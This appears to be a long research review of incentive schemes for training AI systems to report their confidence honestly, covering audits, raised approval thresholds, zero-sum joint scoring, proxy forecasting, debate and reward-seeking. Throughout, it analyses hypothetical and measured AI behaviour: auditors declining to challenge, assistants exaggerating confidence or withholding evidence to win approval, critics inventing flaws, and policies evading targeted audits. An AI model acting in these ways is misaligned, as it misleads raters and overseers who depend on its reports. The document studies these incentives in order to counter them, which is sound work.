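The run with fixed default rewards went much as the theory predicts. The solver improved, and at one point partway through training the auditor declined to challenge 99.7% of the time.

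The solver trained with changing rewards made fewer wrong attempts partly by declining more often, but it chose well when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it made wrong attempts on 57%, compared with 84% for the model trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. It also solved fewer problems overall because it declined so many.

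The experiment had only one run of each kind. Two of the eight reward tables rewarded the solver more for declining than any of the main baselines did, which may explain some of the improvement. The trainers ran the correct tests on every program, so the experiment is evidence about an auditor's incentives but provides little evidence about how well sparse audits work.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a protocol for cases without such tests. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and a judge reviews these plus a random share of the rest. The trainer draws that random share after the answer and the flag are final, and hides the draw from both models. An auditor that never flags anything therefore can't conceal the solver's errors. The trainer estimates overall performance by dividing each result by its chance of review.

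Random review guarantees that some errors come to light, but it may not deter them. Suppose the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers and has the error rates used above. If the auditor flags half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, the judge reviews 55% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then condemns 11% of the solver's right answers and 8% of its wrong ones, so the solver does better by being wrong.

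### Paying for audits and sticking to them

Economists have long treated checking as a cost to be limited. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) built the cost of checking a report into the contract. Agarwal and colleagues cite it, together with *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989), for results on when the best design is to audit at random, at rates that depend on the report.

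For a trainer who uses weights, auditing fewer rejected fixes saves money but adds noise. If testing a fix costs $5, testing 10,000 rejected fixes costs $50,000. A 10% audit costs $5,000 but raises the variance in the constant-score example from 0 to 9. A 1% audit costs $500 but raises it to 99.

Fahad Khalil's *Auditing without Commitment* (1997) studies the case where the person paying for audits can't promise to carry them out. If everyone reports honestly, an audit finds nothing and only costs money, so the payer is tempted to skip it. But if people expect no audits, they have no reason to stay honest.

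A trainer is better placed than Chen and colleagues' client to keep such a promise. The client must sometimes make an investment it expects to lose money on, while the trainer only has to pay for tests, and the training program can draw the cases automatically. Belief also matters less in training. An expert needs to believe that the client will give every option a chance, but training changes a policy through the rewards it actually receives. The audits therefore have to happen at the stated rate. If the trainer cuts the rate from 10% to 5% but keeps multiplying by ten, rejected cases count for half as much as they should, and the assistant has the same reason to steer the verdict as it does under clipping.

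### Where audits don't help

An audit that checks only the final answer doesn't score the assistant's evidence. The assistant that invented a simple mistake to get a flawed proof rejected would keep its reward, because the audit would find the verdict correct. An assistant can also leave out evidence without losing its reward.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an event has a 0.1 chance of happening. One fact raises the chance to 0.4, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.2. If the buyer pays for information based on how useful it seems on reading, a seller who knows both facts earns more by revealing only the first, because that changes the buyer's forecast more than revealing both.

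Whether an audit would remove this incentive depends on what the trainer scores. Suppose the trainer finds out whether the event happened and rewards the assistant with the logarithm of the probability the rater gave to the actual outcome. The assistant then averages about −0.50 if it reveals both facts and −0.59 if it reveals only the first. But if the trainer scores a yes-or-no verdict, the rater says "no" both at 0.4, after only the first fact, and at 0.2, after both, so leaving out the second fact doesn't lower the assistant's reward.

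Audits also can't correct a mistake that the auditor shares with the rater. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their weighted estimate gives the average of the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth. If the judge condemns some type of error no more often than correct work, the deterrence condition multiplies the penalty by zero, and no audit rate is high enough to deter it. Training can make this worse. Li and colleagues assume that their strong check is reliable, and warn that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

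A trainer who weights the scores can let the audit rate depend on the report, as long as every rate is known and above zero. If the trainer never checks reports below 0.1 because those fixes look hopeless, Chen and colleagues' proof applies to those reports again. Without weights, the assistant can gain by making the kinds of reports the trainer seldom checks.

Wang and colleagues looked for this behaviour by auditing a response whenever two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a fixed amount. In training, about 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below this threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Random audits improved the model about as much per audit as targeted ones. The share of responses audited stayed fixed under random auditing, but rose from 5% to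 8.2% under the targeted rule as the model changed.

Audits cannot answer some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that without ground truth, the value of information has to come from human judgement, and a second judge's opinion may be no better than the rater's. Suppose engineers can test 70% of rejected designs, but the rest would take decades to test. Weighting can recover the average score for the testable designs. The others can't be checked at any audit rate, so an assistant's honesty about them depends on whether what it learned from the testable designs carries over.

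## The case for keeping a predictable decision rule

A client who randomises must sometimes take an action it expects to go badly. Auditing requires the trainer to pay for tests, and some of the tests it needs can't be run. Other proposals let the client always take the action that looks best. One adjusts the approval threshold to allow for exaggeration. The others add a second adviser or score the advice against something other than the outcome.

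### Raising the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma model an assistant that is rewarded both for accurate confidence and for approval. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to merge a fix. Merging a working fix is worth 3 to the reviewer, merging a broken one is worth −7, and rejecting the fix is worth 0, so merging breaks even when the fix has a 0.7 chance of working. If the assistant believes the fix has probability p of working but reports r, it loses (r − p)², as under the rescaled quadratic score, and approval adds 0.04 to its reward.

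The reviewer would like to merge every fix above 0.7 and none below. But an approval rule can keep every report honest only by ignoring the reports, and then it can't separate good fixes from bad. Affine rules distort reports the least. Under these rules, each extra point of stated confidence raises the chance of approval by the same amount. The confidence-matching rater follows such a rule. With a prize of 0.04, the assistant reports 0.02 more than it believes, and anyone who knows this can subtract the 0.02. But the rater then approves a fix with a 0.5 chance of working 52% of the time. Separating good fixes from bad requires a much sharper change in approval, which gives some assistants a reason to exaggerate by much more than 0.02.

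The reviewer can plan for that exaggeration. If the bar is at 0.7, any assistant with a belief of 0.5 or more will clear it, because the lie costs at most 0.2², which is the value of the prize. The reviewer should instead raise the bar until an assistant whose fix exactly breaks even gains nothing by reaching it:

(bar − 0.7)² = 0.04, so the bar is 0.9.

| Assistant's belief | Best report and verdict, bar at 0.7 | Best report and verdict, bar at 0.9 |
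|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45, reject | 0.45, reject |
| 0.55 | 0.70, merge | 0.55, reject |
| 0.65 | 0.70, merge | 0.65, reject |
| 0.75 | 0.75, merge | 0.90, merge |
| 0.95 | 0.95, merge | 0.95, merge |

With the bar at 0.9, the reviewer merges exactly the fixes it would choose if it could see the assistant's beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar set this way works for every strictly proper score, as long as the prize isn't too large.

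The prize has a limit because no report can exceed 1. Claiming certainty lowers a break-even assistant's expected score by (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, so if the prize exceeds 0.09, no bar is high enough to exclude every assistant below break-even. With a prize of 0.16, an assistant with a belief of 0.65 would still gain by claiming certainty, which lowers its expected score by about 0.12. The reviewer can exclude it by approving claims of certainty only 56% of the time, which cuts the average prize to 0.09. But this makes the decision random again and rejects 44% of the good fixes. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because its penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite.

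To set the bar, the reviewer must know its own break-even probability, the scoring rule, and how much the assistant gains from approval relative to accuracy. It doesn't need to know how common good fixes are. The scoring rule matters because it determines how much the assistant's expected score falls when it misreports its probability. Under the logarithmic score, the same approval value of 0.04 puts the bar at about 0.82. Misjudging the value of approval also leads to wrong decisions. If the reviewer sets the bar at 0.9 but approval is really worth 0.0625, it will merge every fix that the assistant believes has more than a 0.65 probability of being good. If approval is worth only 0.01, it will reject fixes with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, which it should merge.

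Raters don't all need to switch from rejection to approval at the same reported number. In this example, sorting is still perfect if the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9. A slightly gentler rise does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness. Small differences in threshold within a group of raters should therefore matter little, but the confidence-matching rater's chance of approval rises only a tenth as steeply as perfect sorting requires.

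The analysis applies to raters only when training rewards approval itself. A plain verdict reward has no fixed bonus for approval, because approval lowers the average reward when the answer is probably wrong. The analysis also assumes that every report is scored, including reports about rejected fixes, so the trainer needs an answer key or audits. A trainer who has either and controls the reward can subtract the approval bonus, as in Boutilier's rule, and get honest reports. A higher approval threshold is more useful to an overseer who can't change the reward, perhaps because another organisation trained the AI.

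Under the raised bar, every assistant with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9 still exaggerates by reporting 0.9. An overseer with many reports might notice that they cluster at 0.9, but couldn't tell the belief behind any one of them. Lovén and Tarkoma consider this harmless when the overseer uses the report only to grant permission, but not when someone else relies on the number, as a clinician might rely on a triage score. The same concern applies to an assistant that people will consult, because training rewards it for saying 0.9 when it believes 0.75, and its later readers may not know about the bar.

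### Two predictors with opposed scores

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson describes a hospital ward deciding who gets extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Suppose a predictor forecasts both chances, the ward chooses, and the predictor receives the rescaled quadratic score for the option chosen. An accurate forecast averages 0.91 if the ward withholds care and 0.84 if it provides it, because outcomes without care are easier to predict. The predictor therefore gains by falsely claiming that care raises the chance of death to 95%, since the ward then withholds care and nobody discovers the lie.

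Hudson's remedy is to add a second predictor and give each one its own score minus the other's. If the chosen option has a true probability p, and the predictors forecast r₁ and r₂, the first predictor averages

[1 − p(1 − p) − (r₁ − p)²] − [1 − p(1 − p) − (r₂ − p)²] = (r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which measures how hard the option is to predict, cancels out. A predictor can gain only by being closer to the truth than its rival, so it no longer benefits from steering the ward towards a predictable option.

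The ward also needs a rule for disagreements, and in the main theorem it uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor claims that 95% of patients die with care and the other honestly says 20%, the ward provides care and the liar loses 0.75², or about 0.56, to its rival. If both claim 95%, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the true 20%. Overselling a bad option also fails, because the ward tries that option and the more accurate predictor scores higher.

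The theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the ward takes the option it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and both forecasts for that option are accurate. Othman and Sandholm's result about symmetric scores doesn't rule this out, because it assumed a single expert. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can make this true of every equilibrium, so a trainer would have to build in the competition deliberately.

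Two predictors can also convey more than Oesterheld and Conitzer's single expert. The zero-sum score rewards accurate predictions of the chosen action's possible outcomes, such as whether a failed fix would cause a crash or a data leak, and not only of its average value. It doesn't require the trainer to put a number on how bad each failure would be, whereas rewarding the expert with a fixed share of the client's gain would.

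For options the client doesn't choose, honesty earns at least as much reward as lying, but a small lie usually doesn't reduce the reward. Large lies are riskier because a rival can exploit them. This matters when a reviewer merges or rejects a single fix, where a constant reward for rejections let a lone assistant call a mediocre fix hopeless without penalty. With two assistants, both can get 0 after a rejection.

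Suppose the reviewer merges the fix if either assistant's forecast exceeds 0.5, and one assistant reports 0.01 for a fix with a 0.4 chance of working. The other can report 0.51, get the fix merged and raise its score by 0.39² − 0.11², or 0.14, on average. It can gain this way whenever the first assistant's forecast for this fix is below 0.3, so competition rules out the most extreme pessimism. Competition doesn't help when the fix has a 0.1 chance of working, because the other assistant would have to overstate that chance by more than 0.4 to get the fix merged. Both assistants can then safely report anything from 0 to 0.5. Applying the score to code review is an inference from the theorem.

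Stronger guarantees need less natural decision rules. Hudson proves that honesty about every option becomes strictly best if the client takes an option on which the forecasts differ whenever there is one, and otherwise takes the best-looking option. But if the forecasts differ slightly by accident, this rule can lead the client to take a terrible option. The client could instead randomise among the options they find acceptable. This makes honesty about all of those options strictly best, without the risk of a disastrous choice that comes with giving every option some chance of being chosen.

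A client may also not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. With two predictors, it can average the forecasts instead, provided it ranks options by their expected value or in some similarly consistent way. With three or more predictors, one honest predictor may not outweigh several pessimistic ones. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* solves this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen predictor out of the average.

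The theorem's strongest assumption is that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Suppose the second predictor has no information and always forecasts 50%, and the ward withholds care when both options look equally good. If the first predictor is honest, the ward provides care and the predictor scores (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. If it falsely forecasts a 95% death rate with care, the lowest forecast death rate is 50% for both options, so the ward withholds care. The first predictor then scores (0.5 − 0.9)², or 0.16. The incentive to steer the ward returns because the second predictor's forecast is less accurate for untreated patients.

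Trainers can reduce this problem by making the model compete with a copy of itself. Hudson reports that private information made no difference in the project's toy experiments, but doubts that a general theoretical solution exists without unrealistic assumptions. A copy also shares the model's mistakes. If both mistakenly predict that care is harmful, competition gives neither an incentive to predict otherwise, and the ward never discovers the mistake.

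The toy experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* used eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing each situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated client with random preferences chose the actions. The training algorithm accounted for how each forecast changed the client's choice, so an ordinary accuracy score directly encouraged manipulation.

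With the ordinary score, the model became very accurate about whichever action the client took. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved early, then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving at about the same time. With the zero-sum score, both measures of accuracy kept rising and the client did better. Hudson tested two versions of the zero-sum score. In one, the model competed with an identical copy, and in the other, the two forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. Both versions beat the ordinary score by a statistically significant margin.

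A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to manipulate the client. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a simpler remedy, in which training ignored the effect of forecasts on the client's choice. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler remedy. The version with slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the simpler remedy did, and left the client better off.

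These experiments are good evidence that the zero-sum score removes the incentive to steer, at least in a small artificial world. They are weaker evidence about predictable decisions, because the simulated client chose at random and every action had some chance of being chosen. The results didn't change much in a further test where the client considered only actions of above-median value, but that client's choices were still unpredictable.

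### Splitting the job and scoring against a proxy

A simpler arrangement gives two advisers different jobs. The first recommends an action and receives a fixed share of the client's gain. The second forecasts what will happen if the client follows the recommendation and receives a strictly proper score. The second adviser can't affect the client's choice, so honesty is its best strategy, even if the two advisers have different information.

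For a rater with an answer key, one assistant could argue for a verdict and earn a verdict reward, while another states the probability that the verdict is correct. In the running example, the second assistant would report 0.7. This split works only if the forecast can't change the verdict. If the rater rejects every recommendation with a forecast below 0.8, the second assistant influences the decision again, and the original problem can return. The client therefore learns how risky its decision is but can't use the forecast to change it.

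In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) score several advisers' forecasts against a proxy so that the forecasts can still be used for the decision. In their example, a company must choose which of two product lines to manufacture. It has a noisy signal about one of them, perhaps from a small customer survey. Advisers forecast what the signal would be for each product, and the company scores their forecasts against the signal it has. It can then manufacture whichever product looks better, because its choice doesn't affect anyone's score.

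In their simulations, the signal is favourable two thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. An adviser who gives a product a 0.7 chance of success should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.567.

The company can work backwards from 0.567 to 0.7, so it loses no information, but the adviser's incentive to be honest is weaker. An adviser who believes 0.7 but wants to convey 0.9 must forecast 0.633, which lowers the average quadratic score by only 0.0044. If the company scored the adviser on the product's actual success, the same exaggeration would lower the score by 0.04. An approval prize of 0.01 would therefore make the lie worthwhile under the proxy but not under direct scoring.

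In code review, the proxy could be a quick automated test that the trainer runs on every fix, including rejected ones. The trainer needs to know how often the test is wrong, and the assistant must not be able to influence the result. A second rater's opinion might also work if that rater hasn't read the assistant's message. A proxy can't reward honesty about defects it doesn't detect. If the test doesn't check security, a fix with a security hole still passes, and the assistant scores best by predicting that it will pass.

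Wang and Pfeiffer offer two alternatives for a client without its own signal. The client can give one adviser a share of its gains in return for an honest signal, then score the others against that signal. Or it can ask two advisers for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a correction, based on earlier tasks, that penalises automatic agreement. Either method fails if the advisers supplying the signals collude with those forecasting them.

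The simulation covered only the version in which the client has its own signal, and it used three very simple learning programs and two actions. After about 5 million steps, the client chose as well as an ideal reasoner with access to every signal. This confirms that learning programs can find the honest strategy when the signals meet the model's assumptions, but the simulation didn't include persuasive messages or signals that share the advisers' mistakes.

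### Debate as a source of reward labels

Most assistants give arguments as well as probabilities, and often nobody knows the truth when the trainer has to assign a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a second model's criticism helps a weaker judge label answers correctly. It compares the judge's labels with known results on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

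In this form of debate, one copy of the stronger model proposes and defends an answer, and another copy acts as a critic that may agree or disagree. The baseline, consultancy, has the same kind of proposer but no critic. Because the proposer always defends its own answer, debate doesn't gain an advantage from consultants having to argue for something they think is false.

The researchers measured the labels with macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings.

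| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, because consultancy did better with that prompt.

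In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake. A second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just from extra computation.

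Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that benefited from debate and those that didn't. Where debate helped, the critic recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when it had a critic to read. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement without settling it. The study can't show how much each difference matters, because it had only five pairings and both features were missing in the same ones.

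In debate, as with the zero-sum score, a second adviser with similar knowledge can expose the first one's overstatement, so the client doesn't have to take bad actions at random to discover it. A single exchange seems to be enough. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

But the debate in this study isn't zero-sum, because the critic may agree with the proposer, in which case both win or both lose. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Their results show that criticism can inform a judge, but the study didn't test whether competition makes honesty the best strategy. The judge's ability also matters much more here than in Hudson's theorem, where the client only has to compare forecasts.

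The two methods differ most in how they decide who was right. Hudson's method scores predictors on what happens after the client acts, while debate scores debaters on the judge's opinion. Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate, but they acknowledge that a weaker judge's rewards are easier to exploit than rewards based on known answers.

Suppose a critic believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and gets a reward of 1 if the judge's verdict matches its position. The judge approves the answer 75% of the time when the critic agrees with it, and rejects it 80% of the time when the critic invents a flaw. The critic's expected reward is therefore higher if it invents a flaw, even though it gives that position only a 30% chance of being correct. Scoring the critic's position against the truth would reverse this preference, but the trainer would already need to know the correct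 answers, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

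## The case that trained policies do not fit the theorems

The theorems and their repairs describe an adviser who holds a belief, knows the payment formula and picks the report with the highest expected payment. An assistant in training is a neural network whose weights an algorithm changes after each batch of rewards. Someone could therefore accept every proof and still doubt that the theorems predict what the assistant will do. How serious the doubt is depends on which assumption fails and what replaces it. Much of this comparison is inferred from how training works, because most of the theorems were written with human experts in mind.

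### Gradient steps instead of a best report

Agarwal and colleagues define an incentive without referring to beliefs or motives. In their usage, training gives an agent an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour through small changes to the current policy.

Suppose an assistant faces many questions like the running example, and on each it either states 0.7 or claims certainty. Let q be its chance of claiming certainty. In the simplest case, a training step changes the log-odds of claiming certainty in proportion to

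q(1 − q) × (average reward for claiming certainty − average reward for stating 0.7).

With the confidence-matching rater, the difference in brackets is 0.12. The step therefore favours exaggeration, as the theory predicts, but its size depends on what the assistant already does. The product is 0.03 when q is one half, about 0.0012 when q is 0.01, and zero when q is 0.

Applying the theorems to training also requires a substitute for the expert's belief, because the answer to any single question is already right or wrong. Where the honest confidence is 0.7, the answer is right on seven questions in ten. On those seven, the quadratic score gives 1.00 for claimed certainty and 0.82 for an honest report, so each update favours exaggeration. Honest reports score higher on average only because, on the other three, they score 0.02 and claimed certainty scores −1.00.

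Together, these updates produce honest reports only if the network treats all ten questions alike. In training, a belief of 0.7 therefore amounts to a set of questions that the network can't tell apart, where 70% of the answers are right. If the trainer repeats the same questions until the network memorises them, no such set remains, and a strictly proper score rewards reporting 0 or 1 on each question.

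### Whether a trained assistant aims at reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects more broadly to treating a trained model as something that pursues reward. The essay deals with the policy-gradient methods described above. Its main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that got the trash into the bin, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, but it doesn't automatically give the robot the goal of getting the button pressed.

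Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. Turner also rejects appeals to convergence theorems, which guarantee an optimal policy only under conditions that real training doesn't meet. For example, the agent would have to try every action at least once, and a real AI that did so would soon destroy itself.

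Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He argued that gradient descent usually finds policies that earn a lot of reward, and that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden made the argument that applies most directly to raters, that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Richard Ngo agreed with Turner on one point, that incomplete exploration may leave a model with other goals before training converges. The writer gwern, quoted in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

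The evidence since then is mixed. In lectures given in November 2026 and published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argued that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI on Olmo 3, an open model. In the test, researchers teach versions of a model from different points in its training what its grader likes and what another authority likes, then track which of the two each version tries to satisfy. The effect in the original study did not appear in Olmo 3. This was a small course project on one model, so it shows only that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

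The scoring theorems are about which reports score higher, not the motives behind them, so much of this dispute doesn't affect them. An assistant can learn to claim certainty because such messages scored higher, without representing reward. Its motives matter when conditions change. An assistant that pursued reward would adjust its messages as soon as it learned of a new scoring rule, as the theorems' expert does, but one that claimed certainty out of habit would keep doing so until further training changed it.

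### How training settles a tie

If a score is proper but not strictly proper, some dishonest report ties with the honest one, and the theory doesn't predict which an expert will choose. Training does break such ties, but through factors unrelated to honesty.

Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model as it was before this stage of training. In the usual form, the penalty is a constant β times a measure of how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones. When training fully succeeds, the odds between any two messages are

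starting odds × e^(difference in average reward / β).

If the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1 and the starting odds do not change. The table uses β = 0.05 and a hypothetical starting model that, at a belief of 0.7, states 0.7 in 20% of its messages and claims certainty in the rest.

| Reward | Honesty's advantage over claimed certainty | Honest messages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward, rater approves above 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
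| Verdict reward, rater matches stated confidence | −0.12 | 2% |
| Share sale, cz − c²/2 | 0.045 | 38% |
| Asymmetric rule, 2cz − c² | 0.09 | 60% |
| Quadratic score of the stated probability | 0.18 | 90% |

In the first row, a rater with a firm threshold leaves the assistant exactly as honest as it was before training. If the starting model had stated 0.7 in 95% of its messages, the same reward would have left it 95% honest. This may be why correctness rewards left Damani and colleagues' models as overconfident as they were before training.

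The share sale and the asymmetric rule differ only by a factor of two, which makes no difference to an expert. Here it raises the honest share from 38% to 60%, because the advantage doubles while the penalty for drift stays the same. So a strictly proper score can fail in practice because it is too small. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Steve Byrnes made the general point that regularisation, which includes this penalty, can favour one policy over another that has been getting slightly more reward.

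Other terms in the reward can break a tie. Suppose a trainer deducts 0.001 per word to keep messages short. An assistant that adds "but I could not confirm that the quantity in step 4 is nonzero" loses 0.013. If the caveat doesn't change the verdict, nothing offsets that loss, and training removes the caveat.

Training can also make a style of message more common when the style itself isn't rewarded, because it tends to accompany something that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success. In one experiment, a simple policy chose from a fixed table of actions. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, and the researchers varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common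 when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

For an assistant, confident wording could be such a trait. Suppose half its messages explain the issue clearly, half are muddled, and only clarity affects the rater. The starting model claims certainty in 75% of the clear messages and 25% of the muddled ones, or half of all messages. If training eliminates the muddled messages without changing the clear ones, the share claiming certainty rises to 75%, even though every rater had a firm threshold of one half and overstatement never earned anything.

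How much of this happens in large models is an empirical question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject, and introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

If the starting model settles the ties, a trainer needs to know where its habits came from, which can be hard to trace. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini acquired in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. Another model, the "teacher", wrote those responses. One trait was confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts did not. Similarly, a trainer who deleted overconfident examples to make a starting model candid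 could find that the overconfidence remained.

### What the policy has not tried

The expert in the theorems knows the scoring formula and can work out the value of a report without making it, but a trained policy learns the value of a message only by producing it. In the table experiment, a trait that no output showed could neither rise nor fall.

This protects against some of the manipulations in the proofs. An assistant that never argues for an answer it considers hopeless will not discover that doing so can earn 0.98. But it also limits the repairs. Suppose a model states a graded probability in one message out of 10,000 and otherwise writes "yes" or "no". If it answers 10,000 training questions eight times each, it will produce about eight graded probabilities, so even an ideal score has little to reinforce. The trainers who obtained calibrated models got around this by requiring a confidence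 figure with every answer.

The advantage of honest reporting may also be too small to detect in noisy scores. Under the quadratic score, an assistant with a belief of 0.7 loses only 0.005 on average by reporting 0.75. Suppose it gives both reports on each of many such questions, and the trainer compares the scores. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,300 questions. If the assistant instead claims certainty, it loses 0.18 on average, and the difference reaches that threshold after about 40 questions. If the trainer checks a random tenth of the questions and multiplies those scores by ten, the number of questions needed to detect the small exaggeration rises to about 13,500. Training is therefore likely to remove gross overstatement long before it removes slight overstatement, particularly when the trainer learns the truth from rare, heavily weighted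 audits.

### Raters as a changing decision rule

In Othman and Sandholm's model, the client's decision rule is fixed before the expert reports. But raters have opinions before they read the message, and their reactions change with experience.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how far people defer to an AI they know is usually but not always right. They asked 192 participants four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability, questioned an OpenAI chatbot and then stated a new probability. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's answers beforehand and chose the questions so that exactly three of its four answers were right.

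Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. Adopting the chatbot's recorded answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, although less strongly. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the chatbot's answer to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's answer was wrong, often by getting it to make contradictory statements.

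Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They deferred less and did better when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Both studies are good evidence that a rater's verdict depends on prior trust in the assistant as well as on the message, but neither involved training a model on the verdicts.

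As with OpenTrust, an assistant gains nothing under a verdict reward by misleading a rater who always defers, as long as the trainer knows the answers. It also gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence, because with such a rater its average reward is 0.70 whatever confidence it states. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that mental load makes people more likely to accept a machine's answer, so a rater may well defer more late in a long session. Suppose half the verdicts come from tired raters who always defer and half from confidence-matching raters. Honestly stating 0.7 then earns 0.64 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.70. The tired raters halve the incentive to exaggerate but can't reverse it.

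Raters who favour what they already believe also reward overstated confidence. If half of them start out convinced that the answer is wrong and change their minds only for a report above 0.9, an honest report of 0.7 scores 0.50 on average, while claiming certainty still scores 0.70.

When honesty and exaggeration earn the same reward, the tie can turn into an incentive to exaggerate as raters learn. Suppose raters begin with a firm threshold of one half, and the assistant starts claiming certainty whenever its belief is 0.7, without losing any reward. As the raters notice that "certainly right" is wrong three times in ten, they start to discount everything the assistant writes. "Certainly right" still persuades them, but "probably right" no longer does. The honest message now leads to the verdict "wrong" and earns 0.30 instead of 0.70. The earlier exaggeration caused this change, but the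 assistant was never penalized for it in any single reward.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't guarantee that verdicts will follow a fixed rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked AI judges whether responses broke particular rules. One response told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only a rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole set of rules containing that one. Every judge they tested became less consistent as the set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Training the judge further and clarifying the rules both helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A trainer who adds rules to a judge's instructions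 midway through training may therefore unintentionally change which messages earn approval.

### One policy for every case

An expert can be honest about one question and lie about the next, and the theorems treat each report separately. A policy uses the same weights for every question, so training on one changes its behaviour on others. Agarwal and colleagues note that, in their game between a solver and an auditor, there may therefore be no setting of the models' weights that produces the equilibrium the theory identifies.

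The best argument that the impossibility result overstates the danger is that an assistant uses the same weights for all its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the audiences of many pairs of shows like X and Y. No reward can make honesty about the discarded shows strictly best, but the weights trained to forecast the aired shows also produce the forecasts for the discarded ones. To lie only about discarded shows, the assistant would have to compute which show will lose and treat it differently. When lying and honesty earn the same reward, training doesn't push it to learn this, so it could stay honest because honesty is simpler.

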